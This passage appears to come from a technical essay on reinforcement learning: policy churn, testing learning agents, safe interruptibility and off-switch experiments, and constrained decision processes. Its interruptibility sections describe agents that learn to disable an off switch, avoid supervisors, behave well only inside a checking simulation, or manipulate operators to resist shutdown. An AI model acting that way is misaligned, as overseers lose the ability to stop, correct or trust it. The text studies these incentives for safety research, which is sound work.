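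Much less churn would be enough for exploration. The agent kept most of the benefit when it acted with a copy of the network refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates.

### When the return stays the same

Schaul and colleagues' main qualification is that many changes of action don't affect return. In a video game, the controls may do nothing while a character is falling, and going up then left may lead to the same place as going left then up. They call the set of policies with the same value in every state a *null space*. An agent's policy can keep changing within this set without affecting its score.

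They looked at this more closely in Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, because they could calculate its true action values. Long after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most of the remaining churn was in states where several actions were equally good. The agent changed its action less and less often in states where the choice mattered.

But actions that are equally good for the reward may not be equally good for people. The can-collecting robot might get equally many cans in two waiting places, one of which blocks a fire exit. If the reward ignores the exit, training does nothing to keep the robot in the other place. The robot may pass a test and then block the exit after an unrelated update, with no fall in return. The Catch result suggests that churn lasts longest in states like this, where several actions are equally good for the reward.

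Churn can also matter when neither action is dangerous in itself. For example, people working near a robot may come to rely on it passing them on the left. If passing on the right yields the same return, an update can make the robot switch sides without warning.

### Are explicit policies steadier?

In a preliminary experiment, Schaul and colleagues trained IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, on some of the same Atari games and found policy change comparable to that of the value-based agents. This result doesn't support the possibility, which they also raise, that explicit softmax policies churn less. That possibility seems reasonable because a small change in preferences moves a softmax policy's probabilities only slightly.

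Researchers measured churn, the change in a policy from one update to the next, both as the amount of probability that moved between actions and as how often the most probable action changed. For a policy that samples its actions, the amount of probability that moved is normally the smaller measure, because a very small shift can change which action is most probable. Engineers who train an actor by sampling its actions, but then always run its most probable action, therefore normally get the larger change. IMPALA's churn fell to zero by the end of training, but only because the program gradually reduced the learning rate to zero.

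PPO should be a better test, because its clipping is meant to keep each new policy close to the last. However, updates for other states can still push an action's probability outside the clipping range. Tang and Berseth argue that this effect, called churn, makes PPO exceed its limits.

Small side effects of each update can add up. In one set of experiments, PPO made 320 small updates before collecting new data. If each update unintentionally raised an action's probability by 0.1%, the increases would compound to about 38%. The experiments showed clear side effects of this kind, called churn, in PPO on simulated robots.

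In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured how well PPO and TRPO keep to their limits on policy change. On a simulated humanoid, PPO's largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed low for both methods, and the results were similar on states held out from training. In well-tuned runs, PPO therefore limited the average change in the policy but not the change in every state.

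Their TRPO runs on the humanoid used a KL limit of 0.07. With two actions to choose from, this lets the probability of one rise from 50% to about 68% in one update, if the change is the same in every state. That would be a larger change than DoubleDQN's 9%, but one TRPO update covers 2,048 decisions, and DoubleDQN would make about 512 updates over the same number. Comparing churn per update therefore doesn't show which method's policy changes faster for the same amount of experience.

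Clipping may not be what keeps PPO steady. Engstrom and colleagues compared the standard implementation with a version that had clipping but none of the usual extra code, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. They also tested a version without clipping, using the best combination of extras they found. The table gives average returns on three simulated robots.

| Version of PPO | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
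|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Clipping only | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| Extras only | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Removing clipping hurt performance less than removing the extras. This looks inconsistent with the original PPO experiments, where training without any limit on policy changes did worse than a random policy on one task. The difference is probably because Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately and chose policy learning rates five to eight times smaller than those of standard PPO. Smaller steps can apparently provide much of the benefit usually credited to clipping.

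Tang and Berseth also found that TD3 and SAC, which both have explicit policies, churn less than DoubleDQN. They suggest that keeping the actor and critic in separate networks may help. But they tested TD3 and SAC on simulated robots and DoubleDQN on small Atari-like games, and they note that the robot tasks may be smoother. This comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the explicit policy.

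### Reducing churn

Tang and Berseth developed a method called CHAIN to reduce churn in either kind of agent. At each update, the program draws a second batch of states and actions, $B$, and adds a penalty for how much the network's outputs on it have changed since the previous version:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|B|} \sum_{(s,a) \in B} \left(Q_t(s,a) - Q_{t-1}(s,a)\right)^2$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For an actor, the penalty instead uses a distance between the old and new policies, such as the KL divergence. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the network after the coming update, but that network doesn't exist yet. The penalty therefore counteracts side effects only after the update that caused them.

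In DoubleDQN without the CHAIN penalty, the greedy action changed in over 20% of states within 20 updates. Adding CHAIN reduced this considerably and improved scores. CHAIN also reduced churn in PPO and usually improved returns, with the clearest gains in larger networks. With networks four times wider than usual, it raised average return from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid.

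In actor-critic agents, churn in the critic can cause churn in the actor, and vice versa. Reducing the actor's churn often helped TD3, while reducing the critic's helped only slightly. Reducing both did not easily bring further gains. Tang and Berseth also trained the critic of IQL, an offline method, to completion before training its actor, so that the actor learned from a critic that no longer changed. Scores fell on five of six maze tasks, for reasons they could only guess at.

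Lowering the learning rate is a simpler way to reduce churn, but Tang and Berseth argue that it isn't an adequate substitute. Halving TD3's learning rate cut its return on a walking robot from 4,059 to 2,775, while halving DoubleDQN's improved its score on both games they tried. Their results therefore support the argument only for TD3, and they compared only returns in these runs, not churn.

CHAIN penalises useful generalisation along with harmful side effects. If a robot learns that one wet corridor is slippery, its network should probably also lower the value of driving fast in other wet corridors, but the penalty discourages this change. In a value-based agent, the penalty applies directly to the forecasts, so reducing churn can leave some of them wrong for longer.

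Another approach gives a value-based agent an explicit policy. As Tang and Berseth describe it, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) added a second output to the value network and trained it to imitate the agent's ε-greedy choices. If the highest-valued action keeps alternating between two options, an output trained slowly on those choices should give each a probability near 50%. The agent's policy would be steadier, but people still couldn't predict which option it would take next.

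### Steady scores and repeatable behaviour

No direct comparison shows that either implicit or explicit policies are generally more reliable. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) come closest in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They measure how much returns vary within a training run, between runs, and between episodes of the finished policy. They also measure the worst cases, for example by averaging the largest drops in return from one evaluation to the next. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these metrics.

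On simulated robots, SAC and TD3 had similar median returns during training, but SAC was more reliable on every training measure. Both did relatively poorly on the measures taken after training. Among value-based agents on Atari, IQN was more reliable than Rainbow on many measures, although Rainbow had the higher median score. Chan and colleagues found clear differences between two agents with explicit policies and between two with implicit ones, but they did not test the two kinds on the same tasks.

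These metrics also use returns, which can stay flat while actions change, as they did on Pong. Two training runs can reach similar returns through different behaviour. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated cheetah three times with the same method. One cheetah set off with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. A safety test of one cheetah would be weak evidence of how the others move.

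Hussing and colleagues proved a limit on such differences for softmax policies over action values. If two sets of values differ by at most $\Delta$ in a state, the policies they define at temperature $\tau$ satisfy

$$\text{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) \leq \frac{2\Delta}{\tau}$$

This bound was used to compare separate runs, but the proof works for any two sets of values, including one agent's values before and after an update. If no value changes by more than 0.11, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 0.22 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.01 the bound is 22, which is too loose to be useful in practice. The same bound holds for learned preferences.

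The QED method raises SAC's temperature in states where its two critics disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, QED with well-chosen settings reduced the KL divergence between runs about a hundredfold without lowering returns. Reducing the divergence further lowered returns by about 5% for one version of SAC and by more than 10% for another. A higher temperature also makes the agent try more actions that its data don't cover. In a one-state example with no new data, raising a fixed temperature from 0.1 to 0.15 made training fail, because the actor moved towards actions whose value the critic overestimated.

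### Testing an agent that is still learning

Suppose engineers check a greedy agent's action in each of 1,000 states and approve every action. At DoubleDQN's average rate, about 90 of those actions would change after one more update. The approval applies only to the weights they checked, so they can't assume it holds for later versions just because the score is unchanged.

Developers can test a frozen copy of the agent and let only that copy act while training continues in the background. The Atari experiments suggest that refreshing the copy every 1,000 updates would reduce exploration only slightly. Ten million updates would still produce 10,000 copies to test, so most of the testing would have to be automatic.

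*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends tracking KL divergence during PPO training because it can reveal destructive changes that clipping misses. An average over states can hide a complete reversal in a rare one, so after each update engineers need to compare the new policy with the previous one separately in each state where a mistake would be serious. They can use KL divergence for an explicit policy and a list of changed actions for a greedy one. They also need to include states where a safe action and an unsafe one earn the same reward, since training may never settle which one the policy chooses.

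Some deployed systems already go through a cycle of this kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a value-based agent on the Horizon platform that decides whether to send people notifications. The platform retrains the agent daily and uses logged data to estimate how well the new policy would do. If the estimate is good enough, the platform tries the policy on a fraction of users. A controller keeps the overall rate of notifications close to the previous system's rate. That rate could stay the same even if an update completely changed who receives the notifications, so engineers concerned about particular users would have to check the decisions for those users separately.

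## Does the agent learn to avoid being interrupted?

An agent learns to avoid interruptions if its learning target includes the reward it loses when interrupted. Sarsa's target includes this lost reward, but Q-learning's doesn't, provided the program records interruptions in the right way. Both methods have implicit policies, so the way an agent stores its policy doesn't determine whether it learns to avoid interruptions.

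The interruptions that matter here are *overrides*, in which a supervisor or a program such as a safety filter replaces the agent's chosen action with another, such as "stop". An agent that has finished learning can't learn from overrides, but if it is still learning, they become part of its experience.

### What safe interruptibility means

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these shutdowns as if they were part of the task, going outside becomes less rewarding and the robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. In another building, it might learn to block the shutdown button.

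Their definition describes an override with three quantities. $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that then takes over, and $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. The agent's actual behaviour is a mixture:

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a|s) + \big(1 - \theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy $\pi$ becomes optimal for the task without interruptions, even though it learns from this mixed behaviour. It ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so its learning gives it no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

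A safely interruptible agent may receive less reward than it could. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount is 0.5 and the agent can get a reward of 0.9 on every step without interference. It can also take a route that gives a reward of 1 per step but passes through a state where a supervisor may override it. Without overrides, the first option has a return of 1.8 and the second has a return of 2. If overrides take effect at least half the time, the second option's return is at most 1.75. A safely interruptible agent still takes the second option, whereas an agent that maximised its actual return would take the first and never enter the state where the supervisor can override it.

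### Whose next action goes into the target?

Suppose a robot gets a reward of -1 for moving into a doorway, and the discount is 0.9. It estimates that going on is worth 10 and stopping 2. It is about to go on when a supervisor stops it. The target for the move into the doorway depends on which next action the method uses.

| Method | Next action in the target | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Go on, which has the highest value | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.0 |
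| Sarsa | Stop, which the robot actually did | −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Safe Sarsa | A draw from the robot's own policy, here "go on" | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.0 |

If the supervisor often stops the robot in the doorway, Sarsa lowers its estimate for moving there, and the robot starts to avoid the doorway. Q-learning doesn't change its estimate for that move, but it still uses the override to improve its estimate of what stopping leads to.

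Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning with a table of values is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also proposed Safe Sarsa, a corrected version whose only change is that it draws the next action for the target from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor made the agent take a different action.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If a supervisor stopped the robot in the doorway every time, the robot would never learn what happens when it keeps going. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta$ approach 1 only gradually. Under one schedule they allow, $\theta = 1 - 1/\log t$, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. A stop button that fails this often would be unacceptable on a machine that works near people. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues use similar schedules in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility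 for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and note that these schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. If interruptions were less frequent, $\theta$ could rise faster.

Some researchers have argued that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong give a counterexample using an idealised agent that learns to act well in any computable deterministic environment. They prove that a version of this agent is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, in which its average shortfall from the optimum approaches zero over time. No computer could run the agent, but the result means great learning ability doesn't by itself imply resistance to interruption.

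### The off-switch task

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of whether an agent learns to avoid being interrupted. The agent moves through a warehouse, gaining 50 for reaching a goal and losing 1 per step. Its path goes through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button, but it has to take a longer route to do so.

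Suppose the direct route takes 5 steps and the route through the button takes 9. Without discounting, the expected returns are

$$\text{direct: } \tfrac12(50 - 5) + \tfrac12(-100) = -27.5 \qquad \text{through the button: } 50 - 9 = 41$$

An agent that maximises return therefore presses the button, and would do so even if interruptions were rare. If the probability of interruption is $p$, the direct route has an expected return of $45 - 145p$, so pressing the button is better once $p$ exceeds about 2.8%.

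Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on this task for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow didn't.

Suppose the interruption cell is two steps along the direct route, with the goal three steps further to the left. Going left from that cell is worth 47. The interruption forces the agent up into a wall, so it stays where it is. Q-learning attributes the lost step to "up", and its target for that step still uses the value of going left next. It therefore values "up" at 46, only one less than "left", however long the agent stays stuck. The direct route keeps its value of 45, which is higher than the value of the route through the button.

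This result depends on which action the program records. If it recorded the action the agent proposed, its data would show the agent going left and staying put. One interrupted episode would add 98 of these failures, while an uninterrupted one would add a single success, so going left would appear to fail about 99% of the time. The detour to the button would then be well worth taking. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the action it carried out.

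The comparison doesn't show that explicit policies cause agents to resist interruption. A2C has an explicit policy and Rainbow an implicit one, but A2C also learns on-policy, and its target includes the rewards that follow an override.

### The whisky task

A second task by Leike and colleagues isolates the effect of the learning target. The agent walks towards gold that gives a reward of 50 and can pick up a flask of whisky on the way for an extra 5. If it drinks the whisky, its exploration rate rises to 90%, so most of its later actions are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. This time, people want the agent to take the interference with its actions into account.

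Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values the states after the flask as if the agent will take the best action at every step, so drinking appears to add 5 points with no downside. When Rainbow's Q-learning update was replaced with a Sarsa update, the agent learned to walk around the flask. Both versions store action values and have implicit policies, so the change in update target explains the difference. Leike and colleagues left A2C out of this test because it doesn't use ε-greedy exploration, which the whisky is meant to disrupt.

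Rainbow normally adds up three real rewards before it bootstraps, but Leike and colleagues reduced this to one. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the targets included the results of some of its random steps.

Longer targets should weaken an agent's indifference to interruption in the same way. Suppose the targets in the off-switch example add up $n$ real rewards, where $n$ is at least 2. From the start, an uninterrupted episode gives a target of 45. An interrupted one gives $47 - n$, because the agent loses 1 on each of the $n$ steps and the target then adds the cell's value of 47. The average is $46 - n/2$, which falls below the button route's 41 once $n$ exceeds 10. This agent wouldn't press the button with three-step targets, but it would with 64-step targets like those Park and colleagues used to improve Q-learning on long tasks. Engineers who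 lengthen targets only to make an agent learn better may therefore also make it less indifferent to interruption.

### Four learning objectives

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) puts both tasks into one framework, the *modified-action Markov decision process*. This is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a rule $P_A(a|\pi,s)$ that gives the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. The paper calls $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. The rule can represent a supervisor, a worn motor or damage the agent does to itself. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding whether to step in.

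Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives that all lead to optimal behaviour in an ordinary decision process but can lead to different behaviour when something modifies the agent's actions:

- *Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest actual return, with all modifications included. Evolution strategies do this.
- *Bellman optimality* is Q-learning's objective. The target uses the highest-valued next action.
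- *Virtual policy value* uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. Virtual Sarsa, which has the same update as Safe Sarsa, does this.
- *Empirical policy value* uses the next action the agent actually carries out. Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary kind, does this.

They tested one algorithm for each objective on the off-switch task and on a smaller version of the whisky task, in which the random actions tended to lead away from the goal.

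| Algorithm | Objective | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reward maximisation | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as people would want on both tasks. Those that ignored the supervisor's interference also ignored the whisky's.

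Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, when they store action values in a table, converge to the optimal action values of the unmodified task. Convergence requires that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often and, for Virtual Sarsa, that the policy also become greedy over time. The proof extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning to modifications that depend on the policy in any way.

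Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but they may not have one. In one counterexample, action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with a reward of −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy always chooses action 3. As long as the policy sometimes chooses something else, action 3 has the highest value, so the agent should always choose it. But once it does, the supervisor steps in and the value of action 3 drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, below the value of 2 for action 1. No policy is greedy with respect to its own values, so the equations have no solution and the algorithm can't converge.

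### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" don't predict the result

Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is off-policy or on-policy doesn't predict how an agent will respond. Orseau and Armstrong had divided algorithms this way, and Leike and colleagues used the same division to explain their results. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but the policies they learn can differ from each other and from Virtual Sarsa's.

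The labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" cause part of the confusion. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy in an ordinary task because the policy it learns about also produces its data. Once a supervisor starts overriding its actions, the data come from a different policy, so it is arguably learning off-policy. Checking which next action the target uses is more reliable than going by these labels.

Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies both take later overrides into account, so both can learn to steer towards states where a supervisor interferes less. Langlois and Everitt call this an *adversarial state incentive*. An evolution strategy can also learn to change its policy so that the supervisor doesn't step in at the current state, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. Suppose a supervisor blocks fast driving on any road where the agent's policy chooses it more than half the time. Both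 might learn to avoid roads with this supervisor, but an evolution strategy might also learn to choose fast driving exactly half the time.

In another of their tasks, a supervisor checked the agent in an imperfect simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well only in the simulation, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa misbehaved both inside and outside it, which revealed the flaw in the reward.

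### Can an agent with an explicit policy ignore overrides?

The agents that ignored overrides in these experiments all had implicit policies, but an explicit policy shouldn't prevent an agent from ignoring them. The critics in DDPG, TD3 and SAC learn from targets in which the current actor, or a slowly changing copy of it, supplies the next action, which is close to Virtual Sarsa's rule. If the replay buffer stores the actions the agent actually carried out, and the targets are one-step, these agents should learn to ignore overrides too. Neither Leike and colleagues nor Langlois and Everitt tested such an agent, and the proofs for tabular agents don't cover one.

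REINFORCE is different because its updates use the actual return. In the off-switch task, if the agent gets stuck in the corridor, the episode's return is −100, and the update makes the steps that led there less probable. A2C replaces part of the return with a state-value estimate, but that estimate also comes from experience with overrides.

Overrides cause another problem for REINFORCE, because its gradient formula holds only if the agent drew each action from its own policy, and a supervisor's action breaks this condition. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it would be easy to make policy-search methods safely interruptible.

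Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a one-step task with three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1. The modification reversed the agent's preferences, so the actions least probable under its policy became the most likely to happen. An evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action, which gave it an expected reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa ignored the modification and always chose the best action, for an expected reward of −0.46. REINFORCE did worse, with an expected reward of −0.54, because its final policies on average split their probability almost equally between the two better actions. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work. These results suggest that we can predict little about how an agent will respond to overrides from the fact that it has an explicit policy.

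### Where the indifference ends

Q-learning ignores an interruption only if the program treats it as a change of action. If someone picks the robot up and locks it in a cupboard, the robot's data will contain a choice to go left followed by being in a cupboard. Q-learning treats this as part of the environment's dynamics, so the robot can learn to avoid the person. The same can happen if the program ends the episode at each interruption. The target then contains no future reward, so in the off-switch task, taking the corridor appears to lose the agent its 50 points half the time.

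In the whisky task, engineers could record the action the agent intended instead of the random one it carried out. Q-learning would then treat the random movement as a consequence of drinking and learn to avoid the flask. A robot could use both rules, recording executed actions when a supervisor overrides it and intended actions when its motors fail. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording intended actions works only if the way an action is modified depends on no part of the policy except its action in the current state. The engineers must also be able to tell motor faults from overrides, because the robot won't learn to protect its motors if their faults are mistaken for overrides.

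An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its off switch working. If the route through the button took 4 steps instead of 9, Q-learning would choose it because it is shorter, and the agent would disable the interruption. It would then be just as hard to stop as an agent that had pressed the button to escape interruption.

Approximation errors can have the same effect. In the off-switch example, Q-learning values the direct route at 45 and the button route at 41, so a relative error of more than 4 in the button's favour would make the agent press it, even though the learning rule gives it no incentive to. Langlois and Everitt saw individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switch between strategies on this task, which they attributed to unstable training with a fixed learning rate. Rainbow's result shows that indifference can survive in a small neural network, but the proofs apply only to tabular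 learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest that the replay buffer could favour experience from long uninterrupted periods.

Planned interruptions are a separate problem. If a robot shuts down every night at two o'clock, its operators want it to put down whatever it is carrying first. An agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come won't do that. Orseau and Armstrong say this problem may need a completely different solution.

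### When agents learn from each other's interruptions

El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Both cars get more reward for arriving quickly, so Bob's car can learn to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to use his override, even though it still works.

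Q-learning in each car isn't enough to prevent this. Adam's interruptions are part of the environment Bob's car learns from, since nobody is overriding Bob's car.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show the problem in a game where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but chooses at random on 10% of rounds, so it chooses 0 on 5% of rounds. If an operator also forces it to choose 1 on 90% of rounds, it chooses 0 on only 0.5%. The first agent's estimate of the value of choosing 0 therefore depends on how often the operator interrupts the second agent.

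They define *dynamic safe interruptibility* to cover such cases. It requires that agents keep exploring and that, for any given choice of actions, interruptions don't affect how the agents update their value estimates. Q-learning agents meet this condition if each one observes everyone's actions and learns a value for every combination. This soon takes a lot of memory and computation, because ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations.

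Agents that learn values only for their own actions need a signal that shows when any agent has been interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these agents also meet the condition if they discard every step when the signal is on. Discarding data isn't safe in general. If a program removed every step that led to a particular place, the agent would learn that it can't get there. The proof avoids this problem because interruptions in their model don't depend on the outcome of the step.

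### Incentives to change one's own inputs

Bob's car changes what happens to it by changing how Adam behaves. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a broader version of this problem. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own predictions or behaviour. For example, a system that recommends articles can change which people use it. Designers usually want it to improve by predicting better what its users like, not by acquiring users who are easier to please. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to acquire such users *hidden* as long as the learner doesn't pursue it, and warn that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can make the learner start pursuing it.

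Suppose ordinary articles get clicks from 6% of readers and sensational ones from 5%, but repeatedly showing sensational articles changes the readership until 8% click. A value-based agent with a discount of 0 counts only the immediate click, so it learns to recommend ordinary articles. Now suppose engineers train 20 copies with different settings and keep the one with the most clicks over a year. If one copy happens to recommend mostly sensational articles, the engineers are more likely to keep it, although no copy's learning target rewards changing the readership.

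Selection by score could undo safe interruptibility in the same way. In the off-switch example, an indifferent agent averages −27.5 per episode and one that presses the button averages 41. If engineers train many Q-learning agents and keep the highest scorer, they will tend to pick one that has mistakenly learned to press the button, if there is one. Training and selection together act like an evolution strategy, even if every agent uses Q-learning. Leike and colleagues scored safety in this task using only the return from uninterrupted episodes, which gives the direct route 45 and the button route 41. Engineers could select agents by a score like this, though Leike and colleagues caution that it can fail if an agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

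### Rewarding neutrality about shutdown

Engineers can also change the reward instead of hiding interruptions from the learning target. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues proposed a reward that trains an agent to be neutral about when it is shut down and to do its task well in the time it has. The agent faces the same situation several times in a row and can choose an early or a late shutdown each time. Whenever it repeats a shutdown time it has already chosen, its reward for that round shrinks.

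In a simplified version, each round is worth 1 if the agent does its task as well as the chosen length allows, and the program multiplies this by 0.9 for every earlier round of the same length. Over four rounds, an agent that always chooses the late shutdown earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. An agent that chooses each length with 50% probability earns 3.71 on average. Alternating between the two lengths would earn 3.8, but the agent can't remember earlier rounds, so choosing at random is its best option.

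Thornley and colleagues used REINFORCE to train agents in small gridworlds. The agents learned to choose randomly between episode lengths and to do the task well at each length. The researchers hope that an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown won't give up reward to influence which one happens. Success in a gridworld is weak evidence that agents would stay neutral when they have new ways to resist shutdown.

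As in the corridor of identical squares, an explicit policy has a practical advantage here because it can learn the 50% probability directly. A softmax over action values could also provide the adjustable randomness the method needs.

### Overrides that come from inside the agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands over control by itself. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as $-L$, for some large number $L$. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it can tell, a lot to lose. If its predicted value falls to −1 or lower, a trusted mentor, which can be a person or another program, takes over until the prediction recovers.

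Suppose the agent expects the maximum reward of 1 unless something goes permanently wrong, in which case it expects $-L$ from then on. If it assigns a probability of $p$ to something going permanently wrong, its predicted value is $1 - (L+1)p$. With $L = 99$, a probability of 2% is enough to trigger the handover. The agent also hands over control at random times, less and less often, so it can learn from the mentors' actions.

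Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy never causes a given kind of event that a short program can recognise until a mentor has caused one. This also holds the agent back, because it can't be the first to do something useful if a short program can recognise it.

The design resembles safe interruptibility because the agent plans as if it will never hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen see a weakness in this kind of indifference when people control the override. An agent that plans as if its off button does nothing may still learn that its operators expect the button to work and will scrap the agent if it doesn't. The agent might then "play dead" when someone presses the button. Since playing dead reduces its reward, it might also try to persuade its operators or gain power over them to avoid having to do so. A capable agent that ignores the button's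 direct effect could therefore still resist shutdown because of how people react to the button.

They expect their own agent to be more robust because the handover depends on its internal prediction. This kind of trigger requires a value estimate, so a purely policy-based agent would need a critic that keeps running after training. No computer can run the agent they analyse, and a practical version would need an approximate value function, whose errors could delay the handover. Even the ideal agent could build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop the successor.

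## How can limits be placed on the agent, and when must it randomise?

People can limit an agent by changing what it learns or by checking each action before the agent takes it. A limit on average cost may require the agent to choose at random, which a greedy policy can't do. Checking each action works with both implicit and explicit policies, but it can interfere with an actor's training.

A *constrained decision process* is a Markov decision process in which each step brings a cost as well as a reward. The aim is to maximise expected return while expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

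$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \leq d$$

Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky action, with a reward and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward and a cost of 0. Its expected cost must not exceed a budget of 0.25. If it takes the risky action with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $p$, so the best policy within the budget takes the risky action 25% of the time. A deterministic policy has to choose either the safe action, which gives no reward, or the risky one, which has a cost of four times the budget.

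An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy that no random policy can beat. In a constrained decision process, the best policy is generally random, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*.

The budget limits only an average, so a policy that injures someone in one episode out of four can meet the same budget as one that scratches the paint in every episode. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) say that constrained decision processes are often inappropriate where safety is critical, because they enforce safety only in expectation.

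### Putting a price on cost

One way to handle the budget is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each unit of cost. The risky action is then worth $1 - \lambda$ and the safe one 0. The table shows how often an agent takes the risky action if it chooses greedily or by a softmax over these values.

| Price | Greedy | Softmax, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 52% |
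| 1.01 | 0% | 48% |
| 1.11 | 0% | 25% |
| 1.20 | 0% | 12% |

The greedy policy switches completely from one action to the other as the penalty weight crosses 1. At exactly 1 the two actions have equal value, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 25:75 split to any other. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that building the right penalty weight into the reward will recover the best constrained policy. They add that a fixed weight can work if the limit is close to the lowest or highest possible value, since the best policy is then nearly deterministic.

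The abrupt switch comes from greedy selection, as in the earlier comparison of selection rules. With a softmax, an agent with an implicit policy can take the risk 25% of the time if its operators find the right penalty for its temperature. This frequency can be sensitive to small changes in the penalty. At a temperature of 0.01, the right penalty is 1.011, and a penalty of 1.03 would cut the frequency to 5%. An explicit policy can store the 25% probability directly, but training still has to find it.

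### Why training may never settle

*Lagrangian* methods adjust the price during training. The program raises it when the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it when the agent has budget to spare:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose a greedy agent is trained with a step size $\beta$ of 0.1. While the penalty for taking the risk is below 1, the agent always takes it, and the penalty rises by 0.075 per update. Above 1, the agent never takes the risk, and the penalty falls by 0.025 per update. The penalty therefore hovers around 1, and about one version of the agent in four takes the risk. The versions meet the limit on average, but each one either always takes the risk or never does.

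An explicit policy can also miss the target. Suppose a softmax policy at temperature 1 starts with a 50% chance of taking the risk, and the penalty $\lambda$ starts at 1. Each update adds $1 - \lambda$ to the preference for the risky action and adds the excess over the budget to $\lambda$.

| Update | Price | Probability of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 19% |
| 9 | 0.91 | 2% |
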